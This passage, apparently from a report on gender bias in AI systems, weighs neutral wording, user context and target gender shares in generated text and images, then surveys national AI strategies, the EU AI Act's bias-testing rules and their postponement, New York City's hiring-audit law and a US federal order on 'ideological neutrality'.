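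Neutral wording avoids the choice by not stating a gender. It works best in texts about real people. If a translator turns a Hungarian sentence about Dr Kovács into "he is a doctor" and Dr Kovács is a woman, the translation is wrong about her, even if the overall proportion of "he" and "she" is correct. In fiction, though, neutral wording can leave readers with very few female characters, as it did in the stories about animals. Gender neutrality is also seldom possible in a realistic picture.

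The remaining option is to follow the user's context where possible, since the user knows what the pictures are for. A nursing school that wants to recruit men needs pictures of male nurses, and a historian of the papacy needs pictures of male popes. No fixed share of men and women would suit both. But most requests give little context, and a system that guesses from small clues may fall back on stereotypes, much as language models leaned towards "female" for someone who had merely walked past a cosmetics store.

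Much of the disagreement comes from treating different cases as one. When the user or the facts have established someone's gender, the system should follow that context. When a real person's gender is unknown, neutral wording is safest. The choice between showing women and men equally and matching their shares of the labour force arises only for imaginary people, such as the software developer in an advertisement. It depends on whether the picture is meant to describe the present or to avoid reinforcing it, which cannot be determined by measuring a model.

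The choice of a technical method may determine the target share of women in a model's output without anyone noticing. Counterfactual data augmentation is designed to produce equal shares of women and men. If a model met this target for software developers, its share of women would be about 30 percentage points higher than in the labour force, and an auditor who used the labour force as the baseline would report the difference as a new bias. Weighting the data is more flexible, because the model's developer can set the target at 20 per cent as easily as at 50.

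### Strategies and laws

UN Women describes AI bias as a policy problem as well as a design problem. According to its June 2026 statement, only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy, and 18 had substantive measures. These figures probably rely on older data. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024), a South African think tank, also found 24 countries with government frameworks on gender and AI. Its index covered 138 countries and used data from November 2021 to November 2023, according to Open Data Kosovo's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024).

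In the second edition of the index, with data up to September 2025, 55 of 135 countries (41 per cent) have frameworks that deal with gender, up from 17 per cent in the first edition, according to Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Only 24 of the 55 show any evidence of putting them into practice. The count includes guidelines and other non-binding documents, and nobody has tested whether models from countries with such frameworks are less stereotyped. Most people also use models from a few companies, so a country's strategy may have little influence on the systems its citizens use.

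Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, education and credit. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The deadline for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices is later still. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year when the whole act takes effect.

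The amendment also makes some bias testing easier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a allows providers to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that artificial or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. EU law doesn't class a person's sex as sensitive data, so a company could already compare results for women and men under the ordinary rules. The change matters more for a company that wants to check whether its system treats, for instance, Black women worse than white women.

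Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and a chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it portrays nurses as women, so most stereotypes in stories and pictures fall outside it. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content. These summaries usually don't show how often engineers in the text are women, so outsiders still can't compare a commercial model's output with its data.

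Some rules require tests of a system's results instead of its data. In July 2023, New York City began to enforce a law that requires employers to obtain an independent audit before they use automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the figures, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An audit like this can reveal unequal treatment without access to the training data, although it can't identify the cause.

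American federal policy has also moved against corrections like Gemini's. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". One example in the order is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope. The order sets no standard for how often models should portray imaginary software developers as women.
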